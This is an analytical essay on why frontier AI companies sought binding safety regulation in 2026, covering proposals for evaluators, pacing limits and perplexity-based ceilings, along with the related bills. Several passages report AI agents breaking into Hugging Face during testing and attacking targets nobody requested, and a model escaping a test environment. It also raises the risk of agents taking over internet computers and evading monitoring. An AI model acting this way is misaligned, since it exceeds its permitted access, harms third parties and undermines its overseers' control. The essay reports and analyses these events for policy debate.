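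OpenAI's request closely matched its own recent incident. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing, and SB 53 had not required the company to tell anyone. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wanted developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

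Lehane went further on September 9, when he wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to require common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting from the few companies that train the most capable models. Developers would also have to monitor models for misaligned behavior and promptly notify any organization whose systems their models had broken into. He cited the recent jump in AI capabilities as the reason for backing some California bills that OpenAI had not endorsed before.

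OpenAI's position had changed less than the headlines suggested. On July 15, Lehane had already said that federal law should require audits, incident reporting and strong security. But he had warned states against "policy creep" and urged them to keep to the elements that California, New York and Illinois had adopted. In September he wrote that matching state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

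General calls for oversight also predate 2026. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that governance of the most powerful AI systems "must have strong public oversight", and that same year it lobbied against Europe's duties for general-purpose models. The specific requests of August and September are therefore better evidence of a change than the general ones.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic asked for stronger rules the month before OpenAI's accident. Axios reported the request on June 10 in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework would require developers to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from choosing a lenient one.

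Dario Amodei asked for more in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

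Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about how more capable agents might deceive people or escape control. He believed current models are much more useful to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

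His plan has three parts:

- every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

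Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require the same of other companies. By the end of November, it had begun working with some of the evaluators.

The second part needs government help partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that these restrictions might prevent developers from agreeing to stop. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a law both to make their agreement lawful and to make their rivals keep it.

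### Whether government could block a release

The companies' requests differ most on whether officials should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Pielemeier and colleagues compare the positions of five developers.

| Company | Main request | Could government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency that tests frontier models | Yes, if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
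| Microsoft | Licenses for deploying models and for the data centers that train them | Yes, by refusing a license |
| OpenAI | National testing, audits and incident reporting, with a federal testing center | Not specified |
| Google | Developers certify their own compliance before a major release | No general power to do so |
| Meta | Companies share partly trained models with the government | No |

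Microsoft published its plan in 2023, so the plan is weak evidence of a change in 2026. It is better evidence that a company can ask for strict rules in general while resisting a specific one, since Microsoft also lobbied against the European duties in 2023.

Anthropic took a weaker position when it drafted a bill. The draft that leaked in October would have let officials block a model only by going to court over an imminent disaster.

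OpenAI has come close to endorsing a power to stop development without saying who should have it. Lehane told the Guardian in August that a national law should include a way to pause, The Next Web reported. In a September essay, he wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say whether an official could enforce one against an unwilling company. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists mandatory evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's demands. But Lehane's essay describes this evaluation as a step OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model, and does not explicitly ask Congress to require it of everyone.

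OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in June, has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the blueprint described federal preemption of state rules in far more detail than how officials would measure capabilities, where they would set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments. A law based on it could remove state rules before the national system was ready to replace them.

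### The November proposals for limits

In late November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models may become before safeguards improve. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by a model's perplexity after pretraining, which shows how well it predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

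The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.7, which models might reach as soon as 2027 with further advances. He proposed that developers not cross an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

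Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Without those details, the proposal would be another voluntary commitment.

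Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company welcomed the proposal, published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, thought loss had serious weaknesses as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In his example, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first.

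Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. He suggested also tracking a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

These objections seem strong enough to rule out loss as the only limit, but they don't rule out using it as one measure among several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. A more basic problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. Outside evaluators could fix that with a common hidden test. Kaplan's post discusses a role for evaluators, but the OpenAI posts don't name anyone to do the checking.

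### Meta's case against review before release

Mark Zuckerberg rejected the idea that government should review models before companies release them. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he set out his philosophy in an essay on August 10. In a post on X in mid-September, he applied it to the debate over slowing down.

Zuckerberg's basic argument in *The Future is for Everyone* was that limiting control of AI to a few institutions for safety's sake would create an extreme concentration of power. He thought such concentration had rarely led to safe outcomes. He preferred to spread advanced AI widely, so that no company or government could dominate, and to let people choose what to use it for. He also asked why anyone who believed AI would make most people irrelevant would rush to build it.

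Zuckerberg (2026) then argued that companies already have good reasons to be careful. People won't use agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote, so a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. Companies also face "significant liability if their models cause harm". Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and it "didn't call for everyone else to do this" first. It already used independent evaluators in some areas and had committed most of its computing power to serving users rather than building self-improving AI. Other companies could do the same.

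Zuckerberg feared that even a month's delay could make America lose its lead, so he preferred to share partly trained models with officials. Officials could then find a problem earlier than a final review would, without delaying the release.

The argument about power deserves to be taken seriously. Dave Karpf, who is much less friendly to the industry, also distrusts concentrated power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to letting AI companies police themselves and to entrusting Amodei with so much power, but he proposed public regulation as the remedy.

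Zuckerberg's argument from incentives is weaker. Customers will punish a company whose agent ignores their instructions, but OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face as a third party rather than as a customer. An agent that helps its user attack somebody else may please that user. Liability addresses some of this gap, but only after the harm, and only if the victim can prove the company was at fault and the company can afford to pay. Meta warned in 2024 that liability under SB 1047 could discourage the release of open models, which makes its reliance on liability in 2026 less convincing.

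Meta's delay of Muse shows that a company can be careful without a law. It also seems inconsistent with the claim that a month could be decisive. Meta could answer that its delay did America little harm because other American companies kept releasing models, whereas a government review could slow them all. The distinction is fair, but it supports the other companies' claim that one company stopping by itself does little.

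Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, did not seem to share Zuckerberg's confidence. Zhao was among more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who asked the U.S. government in a July statement to help build the tools to slow AI development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Zhao might still have opposed routine reviews before release, since the statement asked for an ability to slow down in an emergency.

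### Opposition in Washington

President Trump led the opposition to the companies' requests. On September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress could regulate AI when it couldn't pass a budget.

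Trump's tone softened in early November, when he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The White House had preferred a voluntary accord, which Meta drafted.

This opposition makes it cheap for a company to ask for a federal law. Suppose a law would cost a company $50 million a year but has only a 5% chance of passing. Even if the law could pass only with the company's support, asking for it would have an expected cost of just $2.5 million a year. The good publicity could easily be worth more. A request is stronger evidence of sincere support when the law is likely to pass, or when the company adopts the practice without waiting for a law, as Anthropic did with its evaluators.

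### Testing the explanations

Each possible reason for the change should have led companies to ask at different times or for different things.

| Possible reason | What companies would probably do |
|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | Ask soon after the evidence appears, for rules aimed at that danger |
| State laws have made further rules cheaper | Ask for a national law that repeats the state laws and adds little |
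| Competition | Ask for limits that bind every serious rival, with a way to check them |
| Advantage over smaller rivals | Ask for wide coverage and high fixed costs |
| Lawsuits, public opinion and share sales | Ask when attention is greatest, and seek protection from liability |

New evidence of danger explains OpenAI's August request well, since the company asked for monitoring of the kind of attack its agents had just carried out. It explains Anthropic's record less well, because the company already wanted a power to block models before the break-in happened. Meta also disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, but Zuckerberg still opposed review before release. The evidence alone was therefore not enough to change a company's position.

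The existing state laws explain why OpenAI wanted a national law like them. A company already complying with those laws could meet a similar national one at little extra cost, and it could save money if one set of rules replaced several. The Next Web argued that a well-resourced developer was already doing everything on OpenAI's September list. But lower costs don't explain requests that go well beyond the state laws, such as monitoring during training or the power to block a release that Anthropic proposed. They also don't explain why Google and Meta, which do business in the same states, asked for less.

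Competition was also fierce in 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, so competition alone does not explain why companies asked for binding rules in 2026. OpenAI had begun to slow down by August 2026. It announced a two-week pause in some training three days before asking California for stronger rules. Altman and Brockman later said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". A company that has already slowed down has more to gain from rules that make its rivals slow down too. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought government was still needed after OpenAI's pause, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

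The competition explanation fits Anthropic's proposal for evaluators inside every company well, because the evaluators could check Anthropic's rivals. It fits OpenAI's November proposal less well, because a rival could agree to the proposed limit and secretly cross it.

Lehane wanted to exempt startups and small developers, and Anthropic's framework also focuses on the models that could cause a catastrophe, so a wish to hurt small companies explains little of the support for binding rules. The Next Web warned that a smaller company would need a new department to comply, but that concern is more relevant to developers just above the thresholds.

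The design of a limit could still give one large company an advantage over another. Suppose the leader's model scores 100, its rival's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year. A rule that slows both companies to 10 points a year preserves the 20-point gap. A ceiling of 110 stops the leader after six months, and the rival catches up a year later. In his September essay, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress when, according to Karpf, Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI proposed ceilings. Each request therefore suits the company that made it, but could also be sincere, because a rate limit gives researchers more time and a ceiling prevents a known danger.

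Both competition and the pursuit of an advantage would lead a company to want rules that bind its rivals. The two motives would lead to different positions on a rule that made everyone safer but took away the company's lead. Pachocki's disclosures are modest evidence of a willingness to accept such a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

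Legal and public pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI published its November proposal two weeks after California sued it, and Amodei wrote his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to The Next Web, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI's warnings let it advertise how capable its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing down. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in leads to lawsuits, bad publicity and real evidence of danger at once, so timing alone can't show which of these motivated OpenAI.

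The details are more informative for Anthropic. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would probably ask for protection from them in return for obeying the new law. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He also wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, which would leave states more power than many critics thought Anthropic's leaked draft did.

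Amodei (2026) published those views in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 11 days after Anthropic went public. If he had been asking for regulation only to make the share sale succeed, he could have stopped by then. The timing weakens that explanation but doesn't refute it, because a listed company still cares about its reputation.

Competition therefore seems the best explanation for Anthropic's request, with faster AI progress making the problem more urgent. The break-in probably mattered most for OpenAI, but it could have done so by frightening the company's leaders, exposing the company to lawsuits, or subjecting it to delays its rivals could avoid. State laws reduced what each company would give up by asking for binding rules.

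### From words to bills

Support for a specific bill is better evidence than an essay, because legislators can hold the company to a text.

| Bill | Company support | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it before it passed | Law since July 6 |
| Amendment to California's SB 53 | OpenAI requested it on August 21 | Not among the passed bills that OpenAI listed on September 9 |
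| California SB 813 (independent assessors), AB 1405 (AI auditors), SB 1119 (children's chatbots) and AB 1864 (gene synthesis) | OpenAI endorsed all four on September 9 | All passed the legislature; Newsom signed two in September, according to The Next Web |
| Massachusetts economic development bill | Anthropic supported its outside evaluations; OpenAI supported only the audits | Still in negotiation on December 3 |
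| Federal FRONTIER Act | OpenAI backed its audit requirement on September 15 | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Anthropic circulated it in Congress | Anthropic promised to revise its preemption wording after the October leak |

OpenAI's record is stronger than its critics might have predicted in 2024, but its endorsements often came late. It supported SB 53 after the governor signed it and formally endorsed the four California bills after the legislature passed them. Endorsing a bill after it passes can help persuade a governor to sign it, but can't do much to strengthen the text. Illinois is better evidence of OpenAI's support for binding rules, because the company backed the audit requirement there while trade groups were still fighting it.

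The four California bills would also affect frontier developers unequally. AB 1864 would apply to companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it, so OpenAI could support it without taking on many new obligations. SB 1119 would require much more of a company with a popular chatbot, including independent audits and parental controls. OpenAI said it had already built many similar protections into ChatGPT.

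Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Brockman helped finance, was still working against state AI rules. It pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web. Florida's attorney general had proposed criminal penalties and a power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state. OpenAI had not commented on that proposal when The Next Web reported it.

Anthropic has supported more demanding checks, particularly in Massachusetts, but it has not yet put its strongest requests into a federal bill. Its November outline would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI and a slower pace overall. The three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) are meant to restrain China. Congress had not acted on his request when Mowshowitz discussed the bills on December 2.

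Lehane had urged Congress to pass a national safety law before it adjourned, though in August he had thought early 2027 was more likely. A new Congress takes office in January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before then.
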